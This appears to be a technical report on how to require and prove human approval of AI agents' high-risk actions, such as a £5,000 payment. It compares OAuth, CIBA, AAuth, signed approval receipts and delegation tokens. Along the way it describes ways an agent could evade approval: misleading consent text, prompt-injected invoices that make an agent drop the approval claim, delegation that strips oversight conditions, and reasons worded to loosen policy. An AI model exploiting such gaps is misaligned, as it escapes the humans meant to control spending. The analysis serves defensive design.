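This method suits a company that withholds `payment.execute` until someone approves. If the agent already has the permission, it has no reason to request another token, so the authorization server has no chance to ask anyone for approval. The clerk would also have to forward the link to the finance manager, and the server would have to check that she was the one who answered. The informational draft by Parecki and colleagues (revision 00, 25 March 2026) doesn't specify what the page must show or how the token should describe the approved payment. It was due to expire on 26 September.

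### Asking on the approver's own device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, avoids the problem of the browser on the wrong desk. The client asks the authorization server to contact a particular person, and the server sends a prompt to that person's own device, usually a phone. For the £5,000 payment, the main parts of the request might be:

```
scope:            openid payment.execute
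login_hint:       finance-manager@company.example
binding_message:  Pay 5000 GBP, Example Ltd, ref 5521
```

The `login_hint` identifies the person to ask. The binding message is a short text normally shown on both the device where the transaction started and the approver's device, so that the approver can check that the messages match. The finance manager has only her phone, so she can't compare them unless the clerk reads the message out to her.

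The authorization server replies with an identifier for the request. The client can then poll for the result, or the server can either notify the client when the manager has answered or send it the tokens directly. Once the manager approves, the agent can use the access token to make the payment.

CIBA delivers the approval request to the right device, but the client chooses the person and writes the message. The authorization server has to check that this person is a finance manager and not the clerk. A manipulated client could write "£50 for stationery" in the binding message while requesting the broad `payment.execute` scope. The token normally represents the person who approved, so the agent would have access in the finance manager's name. If the token contained only that scope, the accounts service could not determine from it which payment she had approved.

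The company could combine CIBA's phone prompts with the transaction challenge. The client would submit the signed challenge to the authorization server, which would use it to choose the approver and fill in the prompt. The server would then issue a token limited to the challenged payment.

#### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

IBM, the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico have designed a workflow around CIBA. IBM describes it in an article promoting a talk at the March 2026 RSAC security conference, so this is the vendors' own account.

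Agents on IBM's watsonx.ai platform propose actions, and a "policy-driven consent engine" evaluates each one. Routine actions proceed automatically. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends a CIBA request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" to an authorised decision maker, who can approve or reject it. The riskiest actions also require a tap on a YubiKey, a hardware key that cryptographically proves someone was physically present.

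A physical tap is a strong defence against an agent that tries to approve its own request, since software can't touch the key, but a weaker one against a decision maker who taps without reading. IBM claims that the design provides non-repudiation, meaning proof that a specific person authorised the action. However, proving that the person agreed to $500,000 for Vendor X would require the signed data to include those details or refer to them securely.

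As with any policy engine, the bank or a gateway in front of it also has to enforce the consent engine's decision, because otherwise the agent could bypass the workflow.

### AAuth and the person's server

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol instead of another OAuth extension. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, but according to minutes from the IETF (2026), he told the OAuth working group on 1 June that OAuth lacks "the right foundation for what we need". One of his objections is that a client's identifier has meaning only at the server that issued it. AAuth gives each agent its own identifier and signing key, which any service can verify without registering the agent first.

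The protocol offers five ways for an agent to gain access. In the simplest, the service decides based on the agent's identity alone. In the second, the service manages authorization itself, and in the third, it uses the identity of the person behind the agent. The fourth adds a person server, which handles interaction with that person, including how to present requests for consent. The fifth also adds an access server that works with the person server.

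Hardt treats agent governance as a separate layer that a company can combine with these modes. It includes missions, which have a log and procedures for creation, approval, updating and completion. The person server also has endpoints for permission requests and audit records.

The accounts company could run a person server for all its agents, so that the finance manager could handle requests from different services in one place. The company would have to configure the server to ask her, because the person behind the accounts agent is the clerk. Putting approvals in one place also helps attackers, and Hardt's security considerations list the person server as a high-value target. They also list the agent's control of the consent surface, where the person sees the request, which is the same risk that the signed challenge addresses.

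AAuth does not enforce advance approval of tools, so a company that relies on an approved mission to limit payments still needs the accounts service to require authorization before it sends £5,000.

The current version is revision 11 of `draft-hardt-oauth-aauth-protocol`, an individual draft dated 25 September 2026 that expires on 29 March 2027. In June, Hardt told the working group that AAuth had three deployments, with four more on the way, but that he wasn't sure it had enough traction yet.

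### Comparing the routes

The transaction challenge fits the £5,000 payment best because the accounts service describes the payment, the authorization server selects the finance manager, and the new token covers only what she approved. Both servers need new software to support it, and the draft could still change. CIBA is an established standard, so a company that wants phone approvals now could start with it, provided its authorization server limits each token to one payment.

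| | Who triggers the request | Who describes the action | Who approves | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction challenge | Service | Service, in a signed challenge | Person or policy system chosen by the authorization server | Token for the challenged operation |
| Step-up authentication (RFC 9470) | Service | Nobody | Nobody; the user logs in again | Token based on a fresher or stronger login |
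| Lombardo and colleagues | Service | Client, using the service's unsigned list | Usually the user at the browser | Token with the missing details |
| Parecki and colleagues | Authorization server | Client, in its token request | User who opens the page | Access token; approval details not defined |
| CIBA | Client | Client, in the binding message | Person named by the client | Access token, limited to one payment only if the server adds this |
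| AAuth with a person server | Service or agent | Depends on the access mode | Agent's person, or whoever the company's person server is set up to ask | AAuth authorization token |

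## How approval is proved and tied to one action

Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 already requires banks in the EU to tie a customer's approval of a remote electronic payment to that particular payment, a rule known as dynamic linking. According to Gervais in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates the code. A code for paying €5,000 to one supplier therefore can't be used to pay €6,000 or to pay a different supplier.

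The accounts company can apply the same rule to its finance manager's approval, but the approval must specify more than the amount and payee. Example Ltd may send a £5,000 invoice every month, and an approval with only those two details would fit all of them. The accounts service must also check that the approver was a finance manager, whereas a bank customer approves their own payment. Before it sends the money, the service has to check who approved, what she saw, which exact payment she approved, when the approval expires and whether the agent has already used it.

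### The £5,000 payment, step by step

The approver's device and the accounts service have to write the payment in exactly the same way. "5000" and "5000.00" are the same sum, but software that compares characters will treat them as different. Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, defines a format that starts with the type of action and sorts the remaining fields by name:

```
payment.execute|amount=5000.00&currency=GBP&payee_account=example-ltd-main
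```

The format puts a backslash before any separator, such as `&`, that appears inside a value, so two different payments can't produce the same line.

The device then applies SHA-256, a hash function that turns text of any length into a 32-byte digest. The same line always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second line that matches it. Thallapelly publishes the digest for a payment of 100.00 to the account `acct_9`, along with a test token for a different amount:

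```
100.00 to acct_9:    YlHp3M4JIWFPPZIVAwAmYOBOMfUyb2bjE6ve3AD2iaQ
different amount:    dsMPtqVBGb890s_XEMP6w_6zAX6kYDCBjbZ9csGbEXM
```

At 16:45 the finance manager reads the request on her phone and agrees. The phone signs a record like this one, with field names made up for illustration:

```json
{
  "approver": "finance-manager-07",
  "action_digest": "A",
  "text_digest": "T",
  "for_service": "https://accounts.company.example",
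  "approval_id": "appr-3c19",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T17:15:00Z"
}
```

A stands for the digest of the payment and T for the digest of the text on her screen. The agent sends this record with its payment request, and the accounts service:

1. checks the signature, and that the key belongs to a current finance manager
2. checks that the approval is meant for this service and has not expired
3. writes out the payment it is about to make, computes the digest and compares it with A
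4. does the same for the text and T
5. looks up `appr-3c19` and, if it is unused, marks it as used
6. sends the money.

Now suppose the request names a different account:

```
approved:   ...&payee_account=example-ltd-main    digest A
requested:  ...&payee_account=example-ltd-new     digest B
```

A and B differ, so the service refuses the request at step 3. The agent can't replace A with B in the record, because the manager's signature would no longer match. However, the service has to compute the digest from the request itself. If it took the payee from a description supplied with the approval, the digests would match even if the request named a different payee.

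Thallapelly's tokens contain only digests, so the service must hash the payment it is about to send and compare the result with the digest in the token. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the approval also contains the full description of the action, so an auditor can read what the manager approved without searching the company's payment records. But recomputing the hash of that description shows only that nobody has altered it, so the service must also compare the description with the payment it is about to send.

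An OASNT token can also cover the web request through a digest of its method, path, organisation, scope and body. This closes the gap in DPoP proofs, which leave out the body. But the agent must then send the body exactly as the manager approved it. If software adds a space to the JSON, the request will be refused, even though the payment is the same.

### Whose signature the service relies on

The accounts service already trusts the authorization server's signature on access tokens, so the easiest design to adopt is one in which that server also vouches for the approval. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, define an `evidence` claim for this. For the £5,000 payment, it might look like this:

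```json
"evidence": {
  "id": "evidence-5521",
  "user_confirmation": {
    "displayed_content": "Pay £5,000 to Example Ltd",
    "user_action": "confirmed_via_button_click",
    "timestamp": 1791391500
  },
  "as_signature": "eyJhbGciOi..."
}
```

The server signs the record of the finance manager's consent, and she signs nothing herself. The signature proves only that the server recorded her consent, although Liu and colleagues describe it as proof that the server witnessed her giving it. Anyone who took over the server could create the same record without asking her.

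The claim also has no field for the approver, so the service would have to use the token's `sub` claim, which identifies the clerk in the accounts example. The claim has no digest of the action either. The service may check that the displayed text matches the requested operation, but software can't easily compare a sentence with a payment, and this sentence has no account number. The company would need to add the approver's identity and put the exact payment in the token's authorization details.

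The draft is revision 00, from March 2026. It is intended for the standards track and expires on 18 September. It gives two accounts of what the server signs. In one, the server signs the record's identifier, the confirmation and any session details, and in the other it signs only the confirmation. A service that followed one account would reject evidence from a server that followed the other.

#### A key that the approver holds

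Schrock's design requires a signature from the approver. The recommended signing key stays in the approver's phone or security key and is used through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. After the approver enters a PIN or passes a biometric check, the device signs a hash of the approval record. The company that runs the approval system can't forge this signature because it doesn't have the signing key.

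The service uses a signed directory, which lists each approver's key and roles, to identify whose key signed an approval. Whoever controls the directory decides whose signatures are accepted, so the organisation should sign it with its own key. If only the approval system's operator has signed the directory, the service must treat the approval as the operator's claim that the approver agreed. The directory must also link the identifier `finance-manager-07` to a particular person, since the signature alone can't show this.

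Under Schrock's rules, nobody may approve an action they initiated. The initiator is the agent, not the clerk, so, as with the transaction challenge, the company's policy has to exclude the clerk when the company selects the eligible approvers. The service must refuse a list of approvers chosen by whoever presents the approval. If two managers have to approve, each signs a separate record. Both records contain a random value issued for that attempt, so nobody can combine signatures from different requests. Managers also sign refusals, so the company has evidence of them.

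OASNT also uses a device key. Before a phone can approve anything, an enrollment service checks evidence from Apple's or Android's security systems that the key is in secure hardware. But Thallapelly's thirteen verification steps establish only that a key is enrolled, not that its owner may approve this payment. If the clerk had an enrolled phone, the clerk's approval would pass all thirteen steps, so the accounts service has to check for itself that the key belongs to a finance manager.

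Both documents are individual drafts from August 2026 intended for the standards track. Schrock's is revision 12 and expires on 17 February 2027, while Thallapelly's is revision 02 and expires on 16 February 2027.

#### An outside identity provider

Some companies would rather not manage approvers' keys. iProov, which sells biometric identity checks, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September 2026. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes HAPS as a way to bind a provider's statement that a person was present and approved to a machine-readable action. The accounts service would therefore rely on the provider's statement that the manager was present and agreed.

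iProov launched a hosted HAPS service in October. When a policy engine decides that an action needs approval, the service shows the named approver the action and its scope. If she agrees and passes a face check, iProov issues a signed, single-use credential for that action. A change to the amount or destination stops the credential from matching. This account comes from iProov's own announcement, and the specification remains experimental, with only a partial reference implementation. HAPS also allows other providers and other kinds of proof.

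x401, which Proof introduced in June 2026 according to the wallet developer Zetrix, starts from the person's identity. In the specification by Buchner and Agarwal, in *x401*, draft version 0.2.0, a service replies to an agent with a header that describes the credentials it requires. The service writes this request itself and chooses which issuers to trust. The agent passes the request to a wallet or similar program that holds the person's credentials, and then tries again with the result. The accounts service relies on the issuer for the manager's identity and, in Proof's product, on a signature from a hardware-protected key for the terms she approved.

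Those terms can be broad. Proof's *Introducing x401* describes a mandate that a person signs to specify which actions an agent may take and how much it may spend. A mandate for payments up to £10,000 would cover Example Ltd's invoice before anyone had seen it. Under Buchner and Agarwal's design, an agent may also exchange its proof for a short-lived token to use for later requests. This is convenient for reading documents, but the accounts service shouldn't accept such a token in place of a new decision on each large payment.

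| Design | Who signs | What the signature covers | Whose word the service relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence claim | Authorization server | Displayed text, and how and when the user confirmed | The authorization server's |
| Authorization receipt | Approver, with her own key | Hash of the action, policy, service and time limits | The approver's, plus the directory's for who she is |
| OASNT | Approver's device | Digests of the action and text, and the device's own security check | The device's, plus the enrollment service's for the key |
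| HAPS, as iProov runs it | iProov | A credential for one action | iProov's |
| x401, as Proof runs it | Credential issuer and a hardware-protected key | Verified identity and approved terms | The issuer's for identity, the key's for the terms |

A company that runs its own authorization server and trusts its administrators may need only the server's record of the approval. A key held by the approver is worth the extra work when the accounts vendor, an auditor or an insurer needs proof of approval that the company's administrators couldn't have forged.

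### Proving what the approver saw

A digest of the payment doesn't establish what was on the manager's screen. OASNT therefore requires a second digest, of the text. The phone generates the text from the same fields as the payment:

```
payment.execute
amount: 5000.00
currency: GBP
payee_account: example-ltd-main
```

The accounts service can generate these lines itself and check that their digest matches. One of Thallapelly's test tokens has the correct action digest but the wrong text digest, and the service must refuse it. The service must also refuse a token with no text digest.

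This works because the text is derived mechanically from the payment, but that also makes the text rather unhelpful. It can't include a warning such as "first payment to this account" unless the company makes the warning a field of the payment. The manager would need to see the invoice and purchase order separately, and her signature wouldn't cover them.

In Schrock's draft, the signing app must build its display from the exact description that the manager signs. A digest of the display is optional, but a service can refuse approvals that lack one. Schrock added the rules for checking this digest after Thallapelly pointed out that nobody can later verify whether the app showed accurate text unless the evidence covers that text.

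The agent may also give a reason for its request in up to 280 characters, such as "Exceeds my limit; new supplier." The app must show the reason as plain text and label it as the agent's unverified claim. The manager's signature covers the reason, so an auditor can later see what the agent told the manager. Policy software must not use the reason to relax any requirement, or an agent could get around requirements by choosing the right words.

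OASNT also grades approvals by how well the device protects the key and the display. There are three assurance levels:

- `software`: no evidence from hardware about the key or the display
- `platform-key`: the phone's platform confirms that the key is in secure hardware
- `attested-display`: the platform also confirms the integrity of the path that presented the text

The company might require `platform-key` for a £5,000 payment and `attested-display` above £50,000. Enrollment sets a maximum level for each key, and the service uses the lower of that maximum and the level the device claims. A phone enrolled at `platform-key` is therefore still treated as `platform-key` if it claims `attested-display`. If the service doesn't recognise the claimed level, it must treat the approval as having no level rather than assume even `software`, which the device didn't claim.

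### Expiry and single use

The £1,000 rule gives the manager two hours to answer and the agent 30 minutes to act on her approval. Schrock's record has only one time window, which covers both. If the window runs from 15:20 to 17:50, an approval given at 15:30 stays usable for two hours and twenty minutes. To keep the company's limits, the authorization server could check the approval as soon as it arrives and issue a token that lasts 30 minutes. The draft allows this as long as one approval can't produce two usable tokens.

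OASNT is much stricter. The phone should set an expiry no more than two minutes after issuing the token, and the service must enforce its own maximum. An approval given at 16:45 would lapse by 16:47, leaving little time for a client that checks for the result once a minute.

Thallapelly provides no way to revoke an approval and relies on its short lifetime. If the company discovers at 16:46 that the invoice is a duplicate, the approval is still valid, so the accounts service still needs its usual check for duplicates. It also needs to check any value that changes, such as an exchange rate, because a matching digest shows only that the manager approved the rate in the request, and the rate may have changed since.

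To enforce single use, the service has to check and update its list of accepted identifiers in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, it could find `appr-3c19` unused both times and accept both. Thallapelly requires the service to record the identifier only after every other check has passed, so that a damaged copy of the approval can't use up the identifier and make the service refuse the genuine one.

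A list of used approvals prevents reuse only across the services that share it. If the vendor runs the accounts service in two data centres with separate lists, each data centre could accept the same approval once. The manager's signature doesn't prevent this, because it is valid in both places.

After the payment, Schrock's system produces a receipt with the approvals, a record that the service used them, and proof that the receipt is in a signed log. An auditor can check all of this offline, but she can't tell whether a separate service accepted the same approval or whether the company has since revoked the manager's key. Schrock's June revision claimed that an offline check could confirm that a human had approved an action "exactly once". The August revision drops that claim and guarantees single use only among services that share a record.

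The August revision also makes uncertainty an explicit result of the check before payment, which has eleven steps and ends in `SATISFIED`, `REFUSE` or `INDETERMINATE`. The result is `INDETERMINATE` when, for example, the service can't reach a source it needs to check whether a key is still valid. The service must not treat this result as a pass. `SATISFIED` means only that the evidence is good, and the authorization server still decides whether to allow the payment.

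Schrock has tested parts of this design with formal models, mathematical descriptions that software can check exhaustively or prove properties about. When a model left out the step that marks an approval as used, the checker found a way to use the same receipt twice. Schrock also reports that a separately written verifier passed 164 tests in July, but those tests predate the current version. The eleven-step check has only one reference program, tested on 27 cases from the same project. None of this testing involved managers approving real payments.

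### A key, a live person and an understood decision

"Human-approved" can mean that someone used a key, that a living person was present, or that the person understood and agreed to the action, and each of these needs different evidence.

A valid signature shows that someone or something used the key. WebAuthn Level 3, which became a formal web recommendation on 25 August 2026, distinguishes two further facts, "user presence" and "user verification". According to Gervais, user presence means an interaction with the device, typically a touch. User verification may involve a PIN, a password or a biometric check, and the result doesn't identify which one. If a colleague has the finance manager's phone and knows her PIN, the accounts service receives the same result as if the manager had approved the payment herself.

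Liveness detection provides evidence that a face or fingerprint came from a living person at that moment. To show that the person was the finance manager, the system also needs a reliable enrollment record and a trustworthy camera or sensor. iProov's face check is meant to provide this proof of identity. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, iProov's chief technology officer raised the concern at the Authenticate 2026 conference that an agent can have a valid passkey behind it even though nobody has verified its specific intent.

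A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face during ordinary use, so detecting a live face doesn't show that she decided anything. NIST's login guidelines therefore require a deliberate act in that situation, such as tapping a button. Even the tap may show only that she meant to log in. It counts as approval of a payment if the system asked her about that payment and tied her answer to it.

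A signature or face scan doesn't show that the manager understood what she was approving. She might read the correct account name, pass the check, tap "approve" and still have confused Example Ltd with another supplier. Schrock and Thallapelly both state that their formats don't prove that the approver understood. iProov's certificate, which the company calls "non-repudiable", can't rule out that the approver was mistaken about what she approved. Even when the signature is valid, the system can execute something different from what the person approved.

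Evidence of understanding has to come from observing people. Schrock recommends tracking how quickly approvers sign and how often they refuse, and running drills, with their consent, in which the screen shows something different from the actual action. Tsipursky's opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* proposes a simulation in which an important term changes after the agent presents its request. The company would check whether employees notice and whether the system cancels the original approval. Such tests measure how attentive people are in general, so they can't establish whether the finance manager understood this particular invoice at 16:45.

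Tsipursky recommends that the approval screen show the recipient, the exact change, the money at stake and the consequences, and let the approver refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else. The manager is more likely to catch a fraud if she can see that Example Ltd's bank account changed last week than if she sees only an amount and an "approve" button.

### The privacy cost of approval records

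Good evidence of approval is also a detailed record of people's work and business relationships. The company would know when the finance manager approved each payment, which device she used and how long she took. Tracking her signing speed could reveal that she doesn't read requests, but it also means monitoring her performance. The company should tell approvers about this monitoring before it begins.

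Where the evidence is kept affects who can read it. Liu and colleagues put the displayed text inside the access token, along with optional session details such as a device fingerprint. The agent and the accounts vendor can read this information unless the token is encrypted. Their draft recommends leaving unnecessary personal data out of the text and considering encryption for highly sensitive content. The provider of a hosted approval service also handles the details of every action it displays.

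Digests reveal less, but they don't always hide what they represent. Someone who knows that the company paid a supplier a round sum can try likely amounts until one produces the right digest. Schrock allows sensitive values to appear as salted hashes, which mix in a random value to make such guessing impractical. The accounts service needs that random value to check the payment.

A digest is also useless as evidence without the original details. If the company deletes the payment record after two years and keeps only the signature, an auditor can't work out what the manager approved, so the company has to keep both for as long as it expects disputes. A date inside the signature may not settle a late dispute, because someone who steals the manager's key can sign new approvals with old dates. An auditor therefore needs an independent record of when each approval was made.

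Evidence can be harder to delete than to store. Liu and colleagues require organisations to set retention periods, restrict access and provide a way to delete evidence. Schrock's receipts are designed to be portable, so an auditor, a bank and the vendor may all have copies by the time the company wants to delete them. Free text adds to the problem because an agent's explanation may include customer details or part of an internal document. Schrock recommends using a rule identifier, such as "payments above £1,000", instead of free text wherever one is enough.

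Biometric data is the easiest to leave out of the record. Tsipursky recommends recording the agent, its permissions, the person, the version of the request she saw and her decision, without automatically keeping raw biometric images. For the £5,000 payment, the company could keep the payment details, the text the manager saw and her signed approval, while her phone checks her face or fingerprint locally. An auditor could then verify that the approval was signed with her key without the company holding her biometric data.

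## Keeping approval conditions when one agent delegates to another

So far, the agent that holds the token has also made the payment. Suppose the accounts agent only reads invoices and hands the payments to a separate payments agent, which needs its own token. If that token doesn't include the £1,000 rule, the payments agent can send £5,000 to Example Ltd without approval, even though the accounts agent couldn't.

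### Trading one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the usual way to get the second token. Their specification, RFC 8693, is an IETF standard. The accounts agent sends the authorization server a request like this:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.company.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=eyJhbGciOi...
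&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=eyJraWQiOi...
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://accounts.company.example
&scope=payment.execute
```

The subject token is the accounts agent's token, which represents the clerk. The actor token identifies the payments agent. The server validates both and, if its policy allows, returns a new child token. The child token can keep the clerk in `sub`, name the payments agent in an `act` claim, and list the accounts agent inside that claim as an earlier actor. Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce a token that impersonates the clerk.

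The service must base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information. A rule that applied to the accounts agent therefore has no effect on the payments agent unless the server writes it into the new token.

The exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the two tokens. If the company lowers its limit to £500 at 16:00 and gives the accounts agent a new token, the payments agent's existing token keeps the £1,000 limit until it expires. Revoking the accounts agent's original token doesn't necessarily revoke the payments agent's token either.

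RFC 8693 does not require a child token to stay within its parent's limits. It suggests limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, and leaves further rules to profiles (specifications that add detail to a standard). One such profile, the Agent Authorization Profile, forbids the server from granting a capability that the parent lacks.

### The containment rule

Let C be the set of actions that the parent token permits, and O the set of actions that need a person's approval. The holder's autonomous authority is C without O. With C′ and O′ as the same sets for the child, the child is safe only if it meets two conditions:

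```
C′ ⊆ C          the child permits nothing new
O ∩ C′ ⊆ O′     if the parent needed approval for an action
                and the child still permits it,
                the child needs approval for it too
```

To see why this works, suppose the payments agent can complete an action alone. The child permits the action, so the parent does too. The parent can't require approval for it, because then the child would as well. The accounts agent could therefore also have completed the action alone. Conversely, if an action breaks the rule on approvals, the payments agent can complete it alone but the accounts agent couldn't.

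In the simplest version of the example, the parent permits `invoice.read`, `payment.draft` and `payment.execute`, and every payment needs approval. The table shows four possible children.

| Child token | Permissions contained? | Conditions kept? | What the payments agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payment.execute`, no condition | Yes | No | Send any payment |
| `payment.execute`, with approval | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
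| `invoice.read`, no condition | Yes | Yes | Read invoices |
| `invoice.read` and `payment.draft`, with approval for drafts | Yes | Yes | Read invoices |

The child token that permits `payment.execute` without an approval condition has fewer permissions than its parent, so a server that compares only permissions will accept it as a reduction. The payments agent can then send money without human approval.

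Treating each combination of an action and its arguments as a separate member of the set accounts for the £1,000 threshold. O then contains the £5,000 payment but not a £900 payment. A child that raises the threshold to £2,000 fails, because a £1,500 payment needed approval before and no longer does. A child with no condition passes if it permits only payments in pounds up to £1,000, since none of those needed approval before.

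The sets show which payments need approval, but not who gives it, so a child could keep the condition on `payment.execute` and replace the finance manager with the clerk. The server therefore has to compare the details of the conditions as well. The child may narrow the group of approvers, require more approvals or shorten the time an approval lasts, but it may not loosen any of these limits. Copying the condition unchanged is the simplest safe policy.

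The rule also compares each child token only with its parent, so it doesn't limit what several child tokens allow together. Cruz counts request quotas separately for each token. An agent with a quota of 50 requests an hour could obtain three child tokens with quotas of 50 each, and all three would pass the check.

### What the Agent Authorization Profile leaves out

In every exchange, Cruz requires the authorization server to reduce privileges in at least one of four ways:

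- removing capabilities
- tightening constraints
- shortening the token's lifetime
- lowering the limit on further delegation.

The list doesn't include oversight, so a server could copy `payment.execute` into the child token, cut the lifetime from 60 minutes to 30, drop the oversight claim and still meet the requirement.

The omission is probably accidental. The profile explicitly requires the server to copy the delegation chain, which lists the agents involved, but doesn't require it to copy the oversight claim. Its worked example of an exchange doesn't show whether the server should copy the claim, because the parent token there doesn't have one.

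The accounts service is unlikely to catch the mistake. Cruz requires the service to ensure that a delegated token has no broader capabilities than the original, but the delegated token contains only the original's identifier, not its contents. Even a service that could see both tokens would compare only their capabilities, and here the delegated token's are no broader than the original's.

An authorization server that applies the company's full policy at every exchange would put the condition back. It would have to do this often, because agents can't refresh delegated tokens and must make a new exchange when one expires. The profile recommends a lifetime of five minutes for tokens that allow high-risk writes, and half the parent token's lifetime for delegated tokens, so the payments agent's token would expire long before the finance manager answers at 16:45. The company can test its server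 by exchanging a token that has a condition and decoding the new token to see whether the condition is still there.

The company can also block the hand-over. If the `payment.execute` capability has a `max_depth` of 0, the server must not issue a delegated token that contains it. The payments agent can still draft payments, and the accounts agent sends them under its original condition.

### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

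Token exchange involves the authorization server in every delegation, so the server has a chance to copy the approval condition. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) instead lets the agent create the child token offline. It is an individual draft, `draft-niyikiza-oauth-attenuating-agent-tokens-01`, dated 15 June 2026 and expiring on 17 December. Its header lists standards track as the intended status, but the IETF's record lists none.

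The authorization server issues a root token that contains the accounts agent's public key. To delegate, the accounts agent writes a token with equal or narrower authority, puts the payments agent's public key in it and signs it with its own private key:

```
Root token, held by the accounts agent
  payment.execute   amount:         up to 10000
                    currency:       exactly GBP
                    payee_account:  any

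Child token, held by the payments agent
  payment.execute   amount:         exactly 5000
                    currency:       exactly GBP
                    payee_account:  exactly example-ltd-main
```

The payments agent sends both tokens to the accounts service, along with a signed proof that contains the operation and its arguments. The service can check the whole chain with only the authorization server's public key. It enforces six rules, which Niyikiza calls invariants:

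- The holder of the parent token signed the child.
- The delegation depth rises by exactly one at each step, and no child can raise the maximum.
- The child expires no later than its parent.
- The child adds no operations and loosens no constraints.
- The child contains a hash of its parent.
- The agent making the call proves that it holds the key named in the last token.

The permission test, C′ ⊆ C, bans new operations and looser constraints, but none of the six rules compares approval conditions. The hash helps a little because it ties each child token to one parent, so an agent that holds tokens for two tasks can't present a child token made for one task under an approval given for the other.

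Under the draft's paragraph on "approval gates", a deployment may require signed approvals for particular calls, but the chain check doesn't cover these approvals unless a profile or extension defines them. Such a profile should specify how to encode the requirement, how a child preserves or tightens it, what request data the approver signs, how to check that the approval is fresh, and whose keys count, including any quorum. The draft doesn't define any of this, so enforcing approval is left to the deployment. In the example above, the tokens are valid and the £5,000 payment at 15:20 matches the child exactly, so the check permits it without involving the finance manager.

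Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has a reference implementation of the derivation and the chain check. Niyikiza also reports that model checking has found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. That work concerns the rule on permissions, so it isn't evidence about approvals.

### Where to put the condition in the chain

A company that wants to require approvals with these tokens could write the condition as a separate claim, such as `oversight`, but services must ignore top-level claims they don't recognise. Niyikiza allows extra claims as "passthrough metadata". The signature protects these claims within each token, but the chain check doesn't interpret them or preserve them from parent to child.

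The agent writes the child token, so hidden instructions in an invoice could lead it to leave out the approval claim. If the root token allows delegation, the accounts agent can do this without a second agent by making itself a child token that lacks the claim. A service that checks only the last token for conditions will then find none.

The service can prevent this because it receives the whole chain. If it collects the conditions from every token and applies them all, an agent can add a condition but never remove one, much as with macaroon caveats. Applying them all would be the company's own rule, agreed with the service, and other services wouldn't apply it.

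Writing the condition as a constraint is safer, because a service must refuse the call if it doesn't recognise the constraint type. Suppose `payment.execute` takes an extra argument, `approval`, and the root token requires a finance manager's signature in that argument. If a parent token constrains any of an operation's arguments, the child token must constrain exactly the same ones, at least as strictly. The payments agent therefore can't receive permission to call `payment.execute` without the approval condition, and the ordinary chain check enforces both halves of the containment rule.

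The draft has no suitable constraint type. A new type must be publicly registered, with a precise test and a reliable procedure for deciding whether one version is at least as strict as another, and the registry is still only a request in the draft. Each constraint tests a single argument, which must be present in every call. A test on `approval` therefore couldn't check the amount or payee, and even a £12 payment for printer paper would need an approval. The designer could avoid both problems by combining the payment and its approval in one structured argument.

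The draft as written supports a simpler arrangement, in which each approved large payment gets a separate token. The accounts agent's ordinary root token would limit payments to £1,000, and no child token could raise that limit. An approved £5,000 payment would get its own token. Neither token would contain a condition that an agent could drop. The service should record the £5,000 token as used, because otherwise the agent could sign a fresh proof and pay the invoice again.

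### Whose finance manager has to approve

Suppose the payments agent belongs to an outside bookkeeping firm, and a vendor runs the accounts service. The condition requires approval from "a finance manager", and the bookkeeping firm has one too. If the service checks only the role, the firm's manager can approve spending the company's money.

The approver should come from the organisation whose money or data is at stake, which here is the company. The bookkeeping firm may require its own manager's approval as well, since the containment rule lets a child add conditions, but it can't substitute one approval for the other. If the company is happy for the firm's manager to approve payments on its behalf, it has to say so in the original condition. Either way, the condition needs an organisation as well as a role:

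```json
"approver": {
  "organisation": "https://auth.company.example",
  "role": "finance-manager"
}
```

Personal identifiers have the same problem, because both organisations could have a `finance-manager-07`. Jones and colleagues note that uniquely identifying an actor may require both the issuer and the subject, and the same is true of an approver.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is meant to make such identities consistent when agents work across organisations. The draft (revision 00, 30 April 2026) is intended for the standards track and expires on 1 November. It uses `client_id` for the registered software, `sub` for whoever authorised the access and `act.sub` for the actor using it. In this example, `sub` would be the clerk and `act.sub` the bookkeeping firm's agent. None of the three fields identifies the finance manager, so her approval has to be recorded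 in another field or supplied as separate evidence.

Cruz doesn't specify whose approver counts. For privacy, the profile recommends removing non-essential claims when an agent delegates to an outside tool and keeping only those that authorization requires, which it lists as "capabilities, delegation.depth". The list can't be complete, because the `agent` and `task` claims are mandatory. But a developer who followed it closely would remove the approval condition when the token left the company. The server should keep the condition and, if the approval link points to an internal page, replace it with an address that the bookkeeping firm can reach.

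Niyikiza's chain identifies keys, and whoever deploys it has to work out which person or company each key belongs to. The chain also isn't encrypted, so the bookkeeping firm could read how much the company lets its own agents spend.

The vendor can settle whose approval counts when the company signs up, by recording the public key for the company's signed directory of approvers. When an approval comes in, the vendor's service looks up which customer owns the account the money will leave, then checks the manager's key and role in that customer's directory. The service must not let the agent or the contents of the token chain determine which directory it uses. Otherwise it could check the bookkeeping firm's directory, which correctly lists the firm's own manager as a finance manager, and accept that manager's approval.

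A vendor that doesn't want to handle directories can have the agents relay the service's signed challenge to the company's authorization server. The vendor then has to recognise only one server per customer, but it should still ask for the manager's own signature if it expects disputes.

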